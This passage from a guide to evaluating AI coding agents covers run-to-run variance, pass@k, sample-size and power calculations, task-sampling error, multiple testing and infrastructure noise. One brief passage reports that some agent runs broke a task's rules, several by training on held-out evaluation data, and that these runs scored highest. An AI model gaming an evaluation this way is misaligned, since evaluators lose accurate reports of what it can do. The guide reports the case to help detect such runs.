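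Other people can often spot an overly narrow check that its author has missed. *SWE Atlas* had three experts review each task and removed any checklist item that at least two of them considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. Comparing checklist verdicts with test results can also help, although either may be wrong when they differ. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), which scores code against checklists without running it, examines tests that do not match the task as one source of these disagreements.

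If a criterion leaves the design open, the judge must decide whether an unfamiliar design achieves the required result, and it may lack the knowledge to do so. Where possible, the evaluator can avoid this problem by running the program and watching what it does, for example when its network connection is cut. Otherwise, the evaluator can list the known good designs in the criterion as examples and instruct the judge to answer "Unknown" for any other design. A person then reviews that design and adds it to the list if it is sound.

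## How many times to run each task

An agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, even with the same prompt, workspace and grader. How many runs an evaluator needs depends on how much the results vary and how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the more probable tokens even more likely to be picked. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same text.

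In practice it doesn't. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server splits a model's arithmetic across many processors and handles several requests in one batch, and either can change the order. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. The agent's tools may also add variation, for example through the timing of commands.

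One changed token can affect everything after it, because the model chooses each token based on all the earlier text. Bjarnason and colleagues give an example from Django, in which the agent has to let programmers loop directly over a `Paginator`, an object that divides a long list into pages. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched only the file where it assumed the class would be. That was the right file, but the run put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and it failed. The second run searched the whole directory, studied the code more widely, found the right place and passed.

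The difference at token 94 may not have decided the result, because the two runs could have diverged further at many later points. But runs typically start to diverge this early. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, the median first difference came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0, both within the first 1% of the transcript.

Bjarnason and colleagues tested six combinations of model and harness, and in all six the scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at a higher temperature. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score in one harness from 31.4% to 20.4%. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 for repeatability may therefore be testing an agent that nobody would use.

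### How far scores move

Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 configurations, combining three open-weight models, two harnesses and two temperatures. Each configuration attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times, producing 60,000 transcripts. The gap between a configuration's best and worst runs was the 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points mentioned earlier. That gap tends to widen as runs are added, so the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a run from the average, is more useful for planning. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across configurations, with a median of 1.5.

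With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent will differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time and by at least 3 points about 16% of the time. A developer who tests an old and a new version once each could easily mistake such a difference for progress. Jarmak also warns against picking the best run after seeing the results. On average, the best of five runs would score about 1.7 points above the agent's true mean.

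Small evaluations are much noisier. If an agent passes a given task with probability p, the variance of its score over N tasks with R runs each is

variance of the score = average of p(1 − p) / (N × R)

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives this formula for a fixed set of tasks. The choice of tasks adds uncertainty that more runs cannot remove. The term p(1 − p) is zero for a task that the agent always passes or always fails, and highest, at 0.25, when p is one half. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks implies an average p(1 − p) of about 0.11, as if the agent had a 50% chance of passing each of 45% of the tasks and always got the same result on each of the others. A company with 20 tasks of the same mix would see a standard deviation of 7.5 points from one run to the next.

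An overall score can be steady even when many individual results are not. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one configuration of the model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test cases. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 cases passed in some runs and failed in others. Of the rest, 15 always passed and one always failed. In Mehta's runs on SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, most tasks gave the same result all five times, so an evaluator can't assume either pattern will hold for a new set of tasks.

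The models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested are well behind current ones. In October 2026, Nukrai and colleagues reported three full runs of EvoWeb for each of seven newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI. EvoWeb's main score ranges from 0 to 1 and gives less credit for later requests when an earlier one went badly, on the assumption that a disappointed user may give up.

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation |
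|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.694 | 0.004 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.622 | 0.007 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.608 | 0.023 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.607 | 0.028 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 0.488 | 0.032 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.377 | 0.014 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 0.277 | 0.043 |

The two best models varied least between runs, but three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 score within 0.001 of each other, and each varies by more than twenty times that. Part of the variation comes from how EvoWeb calculates its score, because a chance failure lowers the score more when it happens early. An application whose only flaw is a half-successful first request scores 0.50, while one with the same flaw in the tenth request scores 0.95.

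In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied repeated runs of a single task. Agents had to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Three agents were each paired with two open-weight models, and each pairing ran the task 52 times. Excluding runs that broke the task's rules, the six pairings' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, so two runs of the same pairing could easily differ by more than the best and worst pairings did on average.

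When two pairings on the same model were each run three times, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible comparisons. These figures come from one machine-learning task with a continuous score. A benchmark of many tasks averages out much of this noise, but a team that wants an agent for one particular job doesn't have that advantage.

### Passing at least once and passing every time

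Repeated runs can answer more than one question about an agent. The usual score, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Evaluators use pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all k do. If an agent has made m runs of a task and c of them succeeded, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

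where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in three of five runs. Those runs form C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs. One pair consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Three pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 3/10 = 0.3. Squaring the observed success rate, which gives 0.6² = 0.36, overestimates pass^2 on average because the observed rate is itself uncertain.

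Two agents with the same pass@1 can differ widely on the other measures. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@1, pass@2 and pass^2 of 50%. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@2 is 75% and its pass^2 is 25%.

Real agents fall in between, as these results from Bjarnason and colleagues show:

| Model and harness | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
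|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of solving each task, its pass@5 would be about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. The actual figures are much closer together because it nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others. Across the 12 configurations, the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5 was 24.9 points.

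For a developer who makes one request and works with the result, pass@1 is the relevant measure. An agent that updates a company's software every night without supervision needs a high pass^k, because one bad run may do more harm than many good runs can offset. Pass@k suits a team that can make several attempts and reliably recognize a good one, such as by running a thorough set of tests. Without such a check, the team couldn't tell which attempt works.

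Choosing among attempts by score alone can also select an invalid one. In the flight-delay study, 10 of the 312 runs broke the task's rules, five of them by training on data reserved for evaluation, and these ten included the seven highest-scoring runs in the study. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore recommend rejecting invalid attempts before comparing the rest. Keeping the best valid attempt out of three gave a median score 0.0081 higher than a single attempt, a gain almost as large as the spread between the six pairings.

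### Calculating the number of runs

An evaluator comparing two agents can calculate in advance how many runs each needs, using the standard deviation of one run's score (σ) and the smallest difference worth detecting (δ). With n runs per agent, each agent's average score has a variance of σ²/n. Subtracting one average from the other adds their variances, so the difference has a standard error (its typical error from chance) of σ√(2/n).

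The evaluator then chooses two error rates. To limit the chance of announcing a difference between equal agents to 5%, the measured difference has to exceed z₁ = 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ, known as 80% power, δ has to lie another z₂ = 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. So δ must be at least (z₁ + z₂) × σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives

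n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

With σ = 1.5 points and δ = 2 points, n is 2 × 2.25 × 7.85 / 4 = 8.8, or 9 runs per agent. Halving the difference quadruples the number, so a gain of 1 point needs 36. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the requirement for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their study:

| Gain to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
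| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Each run covers the whole 500-task benchmark. The smallest entries are optimistic because the formula assumes the evaluator already knows σ, which can't be estimated from a single run.

The scores of a few runs give a poor estimate of σ. After five runs, the true value could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, at 95% confidence, and n depends on σ². A better method for pass-or-fail tasks, which follows from the estimator in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, is to run the benchmark twice, count the tasks whose result changed, and halve their share to estimate the average of p(1 − p). If 112 of 500 tasks change, the average is 0.224 / 2 = 0.112, and σ is the square root of 0.112 / 500, or 1.5 points. This method uses 500 comparisons instead of two total scores,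 but it assumes that tasks pass or fail independently, which would be false if an overloaded server hurt every task in one run.

Almost the same formula gives about 21 runs per model to detect the improvement from GLM-5.3 Flash to the larger GLM-5.3 on the flight-delay task. Distinguishing the best of the three agents from the worst would take 39 runs per agent on the larger model and 113 on the smaller. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka offer these counts as illustrations, since they calculated them from gaps they had already observed. An evaluator planning a new comparison should instead set δ to the smallest improvement that would change a decision.

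### What five runs can establish

The rule of at least five runs per task is based on Microsoft's experience that results start to settle into a pattern by then, showing whether a task reliably passes, reliably fails or is unstable. Probability gives the rule some support. If an agent has about an even chance of passing a task, five runs will all give the same result only about 6% of the time, compared with about 25% for three runs, so five runs are usually enough to show that such a task is unstable.

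Five runs are less useful for showing that an agent is reliable. An agent that succeeds 48% of the time has a 2.5% chance of five successes in a row, so by the usual 95% standard, five out of five is compatible with any true success rate from about 48% to 100%.

Microsoft also compares an agent with and without an extension, such as a file of instructions, by running each version five times. It says that five successes with the extension and one without need no sophisticated statistics to interpret, but that three with and two without would be ambiguous. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, can check both judgments.

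In the first example, six of the ten runs succeeded. If the extension had no effect, any six of the ten would be equally likely to be the successful ones, and there are 210 ways to choose six from ten. In 5 of these, all five runs with the extension succeed, and in another 5, all five runs without it do. The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven, which is 10/210, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. In the second example, five runs succeeded, split three and two, which is the most even split possible. Every possible result is at least as uneven, so the p-value is 1.

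Microsoft's judgments hold up, but the first one only narrowly. With five runs in each condition, the p-value falls below 0.05 only when the conditions differ by at least four successes. Five successes against two gives a p-value of 0.17. Elsewhere, Microsoft says an extension that raises a task's success rate from 50% to 90% reliably helps. Five runs with the extension and five without would show a significant difference only about 12% of the time. You would need roughly 20 runs of each for a good chance of detecting the improvement.

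The five-run rule and the power calculation seem to conflict, since one asks for 5 runs and the other for 9 or 36, but they answer different questions. The rule is for sorting individual tasks and spotting very large effects on them. The power calculation is for detecting a small change in an average over 500 tasks. Combining the two shows what five runs can do for an average. This table assumes that the tasks are as unstable as those behind the 1.5-point figure:

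| Tasks in the evaluation | Smallest gain that five runs per condition detect with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 5 | 27 points |
| 20 | 13 points |
| 100 | 6 points |
| 500 | 2.7 points |

Microsoft suggests that a team start with three to five tasks. With so few, the team can detect that an extension transforms the agent's work but should not draw conclusions from a 10-point change in the average.

When the results are split, Microsoft advises running more. This helps show how unstable a task is, but it distorts the average if the team adds runs only to the split tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on a task 70% of the time, and the evaluator runs it twice, then eight more times only if the two results differ. Two successes, which have a probability of 0.49, give a measured rate of 100%, and two failures give 0%. A split has a probability of 0.42 and leads to an average measured rate of 66%. The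 measured rate therefore averages 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.66, or 77%, which is 7 points too high. The same procedure would make a task with a 30% success rate look 7 points worse than it is. Stopping as soon as a comparison becomes significant causes a similar problem, because each extra check is another chance for a random difference to appear significant. A team can avoid both problems by fixing the number of additional runs in advance and calculating the final result from the new runs alone.

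It also helps to alternate runs of the two conditions. Microsoft describes a task that passes 90% of the time on Monday and 50% on Friday with the same extension, probably because a model or harness changed in between. If the team had run the baseline on Friday and the extension on Monday, it would have attributed the difference to the extension.

### When every run is expensive

Nine runs of 500 tasks for each of two agents come to 9,000 attempts. That may be practical for short bug fixes, but newer benchmarks have much longer tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows up to eight hours per task. Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion tokens for its leaderboard entry and Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion, so repeating the evaluation takes over three times as many tokens for Sonnet 5.

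A noisy model can be much less expensive to measure than a steadier one if its runs are cheaper. At EvoWeb's published costs, Sonnet 4.6 cost $9.93 per application, or about $318 for a full run of all 32. Its standard deviation, adjusted for the small number of runs, is 3.4 points on a scale of 100. By the formula, detecting a 2-point gain would take 47 runs per agent, at a cost of nearly $15,000. GPT 5.6 Luna is noisier and would need 109 runs, but they would cost only about $1,300 because each full run costs under $12. The standard deviations are too uncertain to treat these totals as more than rough estimates.

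Longer tasks will make repeated runs more expensive. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's original measurements showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Horizons that double every four months grow eightfold in a year. If the cost of an attempt rose in proportion to the length of the task, an evaluator who kept pace with the models would pay eight times as much after a year for the same number of runs.

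Tasks near a model's time horizon also have the least predictable results, because the model succeeds on them about half the time and p(1 − p) is greatest at p = 0.5. In its January update, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. If a model had a 50% chance of success on each of those 31 tasks, its score on a single run would have a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and detecting a 10-point gain would take 13 runs per model. METR named random noise during a run as one reason its estimates for some models had changed since the previous version.

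Some single tasks cost as much to run as a whole benchmark. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model and let them spend up to $10,000. Nine runs at that limit would cost $90,000. Evaluators with small budgets will often be able to detect only large differences, and should then report the smallest difference they could have detected.

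Measuring the noise once and reusing the estimate reduces the number of runs needed. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran each of eight baseline settings three times. It repeated only nine of its 24 modified settings and ran the other 15 once, assuming that the modifications did not change the amount of noise. This saves many runs but makes small differences harder to detect. With σ = 1.5 points, comparing one run with the average of three detects a difference of 4.9 points with 80% power, while running both settings three times would detect a difference of 3.4 points.

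Evaluators can also give more runs to the tasks with the least certain results. Tasks that the agent always passed or always failed in an earlier evaluation add little noise to the score. The evaluator can plan two new runs for each of those tasks and ten for each unstable one, leaving the earlier runs out of the score. The score should be the average of the tasks' individual success rates, because pooling all the attempts would give each unstable task five times the weight of a stable one.

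Cost figures need repeated runs as well. In the flight-delay study, three identical runs of the agent Hermes on one model would have cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09 at list prices. Across the 25 pairings with complete records, the most expensive of three runs typically cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest. Comparing two agents' costs from one run each can therefore be as misleading as comparing their scores in the same way.

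## When a difference between two agents is real

Suppose agent A always passes the same 52 of 100 tasks, and agent B always passes the same 50. A certainly beats B on these tasks, and repeating the runs would change nothing. It is much less certain that A would also beat B on another 100 tasks of the same kind, because a lead of two tasks could easily come from the choice of tasks. Wang (2025) uses a similar example in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* to separate these two questions.

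More runs help answer the first question. Answering the second also requires more tasks, because testing an agent on only some of the tasks the evaluator cares about introduces task-sampling error.

### The margin of error of one score

The earlier calculations of how many runs to make treated the set of tasks as fixed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, instead imagines that someone drew the tasks at random from a much larger, unseen collection. The variance of an agent's score is then

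variance of the score = (B + W/k) / n

for n tasks with k runs each. B is the between-task variance, which measures how widely the tasks' true success rates are spread. W is the within-task variance, the average of p(1 − p) from the previous section.

Suppose an agent succeeds 65% of the time on a benchmark of 89 tasks, the size of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with a between-task variance B of 0.1475 and a within-task variance W of 0.08. With one run per task, the standard error is √(0.2275/89), or 5.1 points. Five runs per task reduce it to 4.3 points, but no number of runs can bring it below 4.1, because more runs don't reduce B/89. For a claim about these 89 tasks alone, B drops out of the formula, and the standard error is 3.0 points with one run per task and 1.3 with five.

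A common mistake is to treat the 5 × 89 = 445 attempts as 445 separate tasks. This gives a standard error of 2.3 points, which is too small for estimating performance on new tasks and too large for estimating it on the existing ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* measured the effect of this mistake on 99 short programming problems, with 16 models and five runs each. Pooling the runs made the margin of error about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's margin for new problems by only 14%.

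Running 445 different tasks once each would give a standard error of 2.3 points, but good tasks are expensive to write. If a new task costs c times as much as a run, a fixed budget gives the most precise score at about √(c × W/B) runs per task. In this example, five runs per task is best when a task costs about 46 times as much as a run.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

If two agents attempt different sets of tasks, the variances of their scores add up. With five runs per task, the difference between them has a standard error of 4.3 × √2, or 6.1 points. If they attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and much of this error cancels. To take advantage of that, the evaluator subtracts one agent's success rate from the other's on each task and calculates the standard error from those differences. This is a paired comparison. Miller gives an equivalent formula:

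SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

SE is the standard error, and r is the correlation between the two agents' task scores. It is 1 if the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. A correlation of 0.7 reduces the standard error from 6.1 to 3.3 points with no extra runs.

Pairing eliminates only the variance in question difficulty that the two agents share, although Anthropic's summary of Miller's paper describes it as eliminating the variance in question difficulty without that qualification. If agent A is better at database tasks and agent B at web pages, the difference between their scores still depends on how many of each the benchmark contains.

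The example also shows what extra runs add to a paired comparison:

| Runs per task | Different tasks for each agent | Same tasks, conclusion about new tasks | Same tasks, conclusion about these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 points | 5.0 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 6.1 points | 3.3 points | 1.9 points |
| Unlimited | 5.8 points | 2.7 points | 0 |

Going from one run to five narrows the margin of error for new tasks by a third in the paired comparison, but by only 15% when the agents attempt different tasks. Pairing removes much of the task variance but none of the run-to-run variance, so repeated runs can reduce a larger share of what remains. Wang found this pattern in real results from many benchmarks. In one comparison of two models trained from the same starting point, the run-to-run error on SWE-bench Verified was about six times the task-sampling error. Averaging five successive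 versions of each model raised the better one's lead from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

A company that tests one agent with and without a file of instructions is in a similar position, because the same tasks will probably be hard in both conditions. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) estimated the smallest difference that its paired comparisons of trained models could detect, starting from a list of 500 tasks. It was 1.2 to 1.4 points with four runs per task and 0.9 to 1.1 points with eight.

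An evaluation has 80% power to detect a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. With 89 tasks and five runs, that is about 9 points. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 855 tasks, far more than most evaluations have. Miller calculates a similar number, 969, for a hypothetical benchmark with no run-to-run noise.

A more detailed score can sometimes substitute for more tasks. *UserSWE* (2026) tested 11 coding agents on 72 tasks. Scoring agents by whether they resolved each task separated only 5 of the 55 pairs, while a more detailed measure separated 17. The extra precision is useful only if the detailed measure reflects something the evaluator cares about.

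### When there are too few tasks for the usual formula

Miller's margins rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred tasks. They simulated evaluations with known success rates and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true rate. With 100 tasks, the usual interval contained it 92.5% of the time. On small sets, the paired and clustered versions also fell short of 95%, as did the bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the data.

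The usual formula for standard error is most clearly wrong at extreme scores. If an agent passes all 20 of a company's tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the agent could never fail. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend along with Bayesian methods, runs from 84% to 100%. At 100 tasks the problem is milder, and widening the usual interval by about a tenth would roughly correct it. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual formula works with enough tasks, but they don't name a cutoff because it depends on the data.

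The Wilson interval assumes one pass or fail per task, so it does not suit tasks that the agent has run several times. A permutation test can compare two agents in that case. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* takes the difference between two models' average scores on each of its 100 tasks, then flips the signs of these differences at random 20,000 times. If the models were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favor one model as the other. The p-value is the share of random flips that produce an average difference at least as large as the observed one.

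With only five tasks, this test can't meet the usual standard (p < 0.05) for concluding that an agent would also win on other tasks, even if it wins all five in every run. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign the signs, and only two of them give one agent the lead on every task, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

### Neighbors on a leaderboard

Terminal-Bench 2.0 publishes the results of at least five attempts at each of its 89 tasks. An independent analysis of 26 agents on its leaderboard used a bootstrap that keeps all the runs of a task together. The bootstrap repeatedly draws 89 tasks at random, allowing duplicates, and recalculates the gap between two agents' scores each time. If zero lies within the middle 95% of the resulting gaps, the data do not show a real difference between the agents.

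By this method, 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbors on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart. The agents in 5th to 13th place all scored between 62% and 67%. Of all 325 possible pairs, 77% could be told apart after correcting for the number of tests. The leaderboard therefore distinguishes strong agents from weak ones well, but provides almost no evidence about whether the sixth agent is better than the seventh. Treating the 52,104 attempts as independent would have made the margins of error about half as wide and many of the ranks look more secure than they were.

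SWE-bench Verified has over five times as many tasks, but its leading agents are also closer in score. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the top 30 submissions, which date from 2025 or earlier. For each pair they used McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that one agent solved and the other did not. Neighboring submissions typically disagreed on 61 tasks, and the higher-ranked one led by a single task. With 61 disagreements, one agent has to win about 39 for the difference to be significant, a lead of 17 tasks or 3.4 percentage points. None of the 29 neighboring pairs came close to a significant difference.

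On the original 2,294-task version of SWE-bench, the same test separated 14 of 23 neighboring pairs. The larger number of tasks helped, and so did the wide range of scores, from 0.2% to 52.6%. Neighboring agents typically differed by 42 solved tasks.

### Whether a fixed benchmark needs the wider margin

A benchmark's owner can reply that this allowance for new tasks is unnecessary because the tasks are fixed. Everyone who runs SWE-bench Verified, for example, gets the same 500. Ye (2026) defends this view in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, for reports about a fixed, published benchmark and for comparisons of two models on the same problems. If an agent always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest, it will score 50% on every repeat. For 100 such tasks, the formula would still give a margin of 5 points,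 even though the score would not vary.

Wang thinks people rarely care only about the specific tasks in a benchmark. A learner driver may need to know only the published test questions, and solving one famous open problem is an achievement even if the solver can't solve others, but most people read a benchmark to learn about an ability. Wang therefore calls the published Terminal-Bench intervals incorrect, because they include only run-to-run noise. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* uses intervals based on task sampling for its headline figures and also reports run-to-run intervals so that readers can compare them with Terminal-Bench's.

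Ye also recommends the wider margin when the problems represent a larger population, so the two positions differ less than they seem to. Suppose A leads B by 4 points in the 89-task example, with five runs per task. That lead is 2.1 standard errors if the claim is about these tasks, but only 1.2 if it is about new ones. The result supports the claim that A beat B on this benchmark, but not yet the claim that A is better at this kind of work. A company choosing an agent needs the second claim, unless the tasks in the evaluation are the entire job, such as 40 particular programs it wants to convert to a new language.

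Even the wider margin accounts only for other tasks that someone might have selected in the same way. It does not correct for using a benchmark of bug fixes to judge how well agents design new features. Few benchmarks are random samples of anything, so *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* calls the larger population behind its own problems an idealization.

### Tasks that come in groups

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Tasks from one project tend to be easy or hard together, so each additional one adds less information than a task from somewhere new. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

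design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of tasks from each source and ρ is the correlation between results on tasks that share a source. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of unrelated tasks they are worth.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on public SWE-bench Verified results. The typical correlation within a project was only about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave only about as much information as 26 chosen at random from the whole benchmark. Variants of one template are much more strongly correlated. In a set of school mathematics problems, the correlation was about 0.74, so 100 problems made from 10 templates give about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. A company that counts ten versions of "add a login page" as ten tasks is likely to overestimate how much evidence it has in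 the same way.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for the correlation within each group. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, they were three times as large as ordinary standard errors. But the correction needs a reasonable number of groups. When Qiu drew 20 tasks from each of two projects and resampled whole projects, the 95% intervals contained the full benchmark score only 53% of the time. Resampling projects is impossible with only one. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results, and ten earlier submissions were usually enough to predict the extra error of a typical new one. Taking a few tasks from each of many projects is even simpler.

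### Testing many changes

If a team tests 20 useless changes to its instructions, each at the usual 5% threshold, and the tests are independent, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one that appears to matter. Leaderboards have the same problem on a larger scale, because 30 agents form 435 pairs.

Two corrections are common. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false finding. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false findings but aims to keep their expected share of all findings below 5%. Holm's method suits a team deciding whether to make an expensive switch to another agent, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits one looking for ideas to test again. Of the 435 pairs that Liu and colleagues compared,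 194 were significant before correction and 41 after Holm's.

A difference that fails these tests may still exist. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) ran Claude on 15 tasks, three times each, with no file of project instructions, with the file always present, and with only selected parts of it. The success rates were 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6%. With only 15 tasks, an effect of several points in either direction could easily go undetected, so these rates are not enough to conclude that the file makes no difference and can be deleted. The study therefore used an equivalence test, in which two conditions count as equal for practical purposes only if the whole 95% interval for their difference lies within a margin chosen as too small to matter. In the 89-task example, a measured difference of zero would have an interval of about ±6.5 points, so it could not establish that two agents are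 within 3 points of each other.

### The score of the version that won

Corrections for multiple tests limit false findings, but the winning score still tends to be too high, because the version with the highest score usually got there partly through luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose a team tries 16 rewrites of its agent's instructions on the 89 tasks, five runs each, and all 16 are equally good. If their task scores correlate at 0.7, the highest-scoring one will on average score about 4 points above the group's mean.

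Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much selection inflates a winning score. They had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for solving mathematics problems or sorting short texts into categories, and keep any version that scored higher. With 16 test items, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on 600 items not used for selection. With 256 test items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Stricter rules for accepting a new version did not reliably lead to better final instructions, so a team may do just as well by accepting the top scorer, provided it does not use the winning score to report the gain.

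Rerunning the winner removes the luck of the original runs. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) did this while improving an agent's harness in rounds. Three accepted versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when selected, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when rerun. An inflated score can also block later progress. In another series, the next eight candidates all failed to beat one lucky result, although their scores were within the noise. The researchers now rerun each accepted version before judging the next candidate.

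A version may suit the tasks used to choose it unusually well, and rerunning those tasks cannot show this, so the team also needs to test it on other tasks. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) divides each benchmark into three parts. An AI system that is improving a harness sees detailed results on the first part and only total scores on the second, which it uses to choose a version. The third part stays hidden until the system submits its choice. These hidden tasks may be harder or easier than the others, so progress should be measured against the original harness's score on them, as *HarnessOpt-Bench* does.

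Scores on small hidden sets have wide margins of error. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias, but individual estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points. The hidden tasks may also share peculiarities with the ones used for tuning. In the flight-delay study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the agents improved their programs using flights from 2005 and 2006, and the hidden test used other flights from 2006. On flights from 2007, the programs kept only a third of their gain over the starting code.

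## How hardware limits, time limits and software versions change the score

A statistical test can show that a gap between two scores is too large to be chance, but not that the agents caused it. If one agent had twice as much memory, or ran a week later in a newer version of its harness, that may explain the gap instead. In a controlled environment, the evaluator keeps everything that could change the result constant, varies it deliberately, or at least records it.

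A test environment can be controlled without being representative of real use. A company whose customers use Windows can still compare agents fairly in identical Linux containers (isolated environments with their own files and software). Testing each agent on a different customer's laptop would be realistic, but any difference in scores could then be due to the laptops rather than the agents.

Controlling the test environment matters less for a model that only returns text, because the evaluator's computer has almost no effect on what the model writes. But a coding agent installs packages, compiles programs and runs tests, which takes memory, processor time and a network connection. If any of these is inadequate, the agent can fail a task it would otherwise have solved.

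### How memory limits changed Terminal-Bench scores

When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own servers, its scores did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, traces the mismatch to differences in how Anthropic's system and the leaderboard's enforced the benchmark's resource limits.

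Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. The software that runs containers reserves a guaranteed allocation of memory for each one and kills any container that reaches a separate hard limit. Anthropic had set both the allocation and the limit to the recommended amount, so if a task's recommendation was 4 GB, a brief spike to 4.1 GB ended the run. The leaderboard's containers could temporarily exceed their allocation without being killed.

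Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six configurations, from strict enforcement to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. It gives these figures for three of them:

| Hard limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

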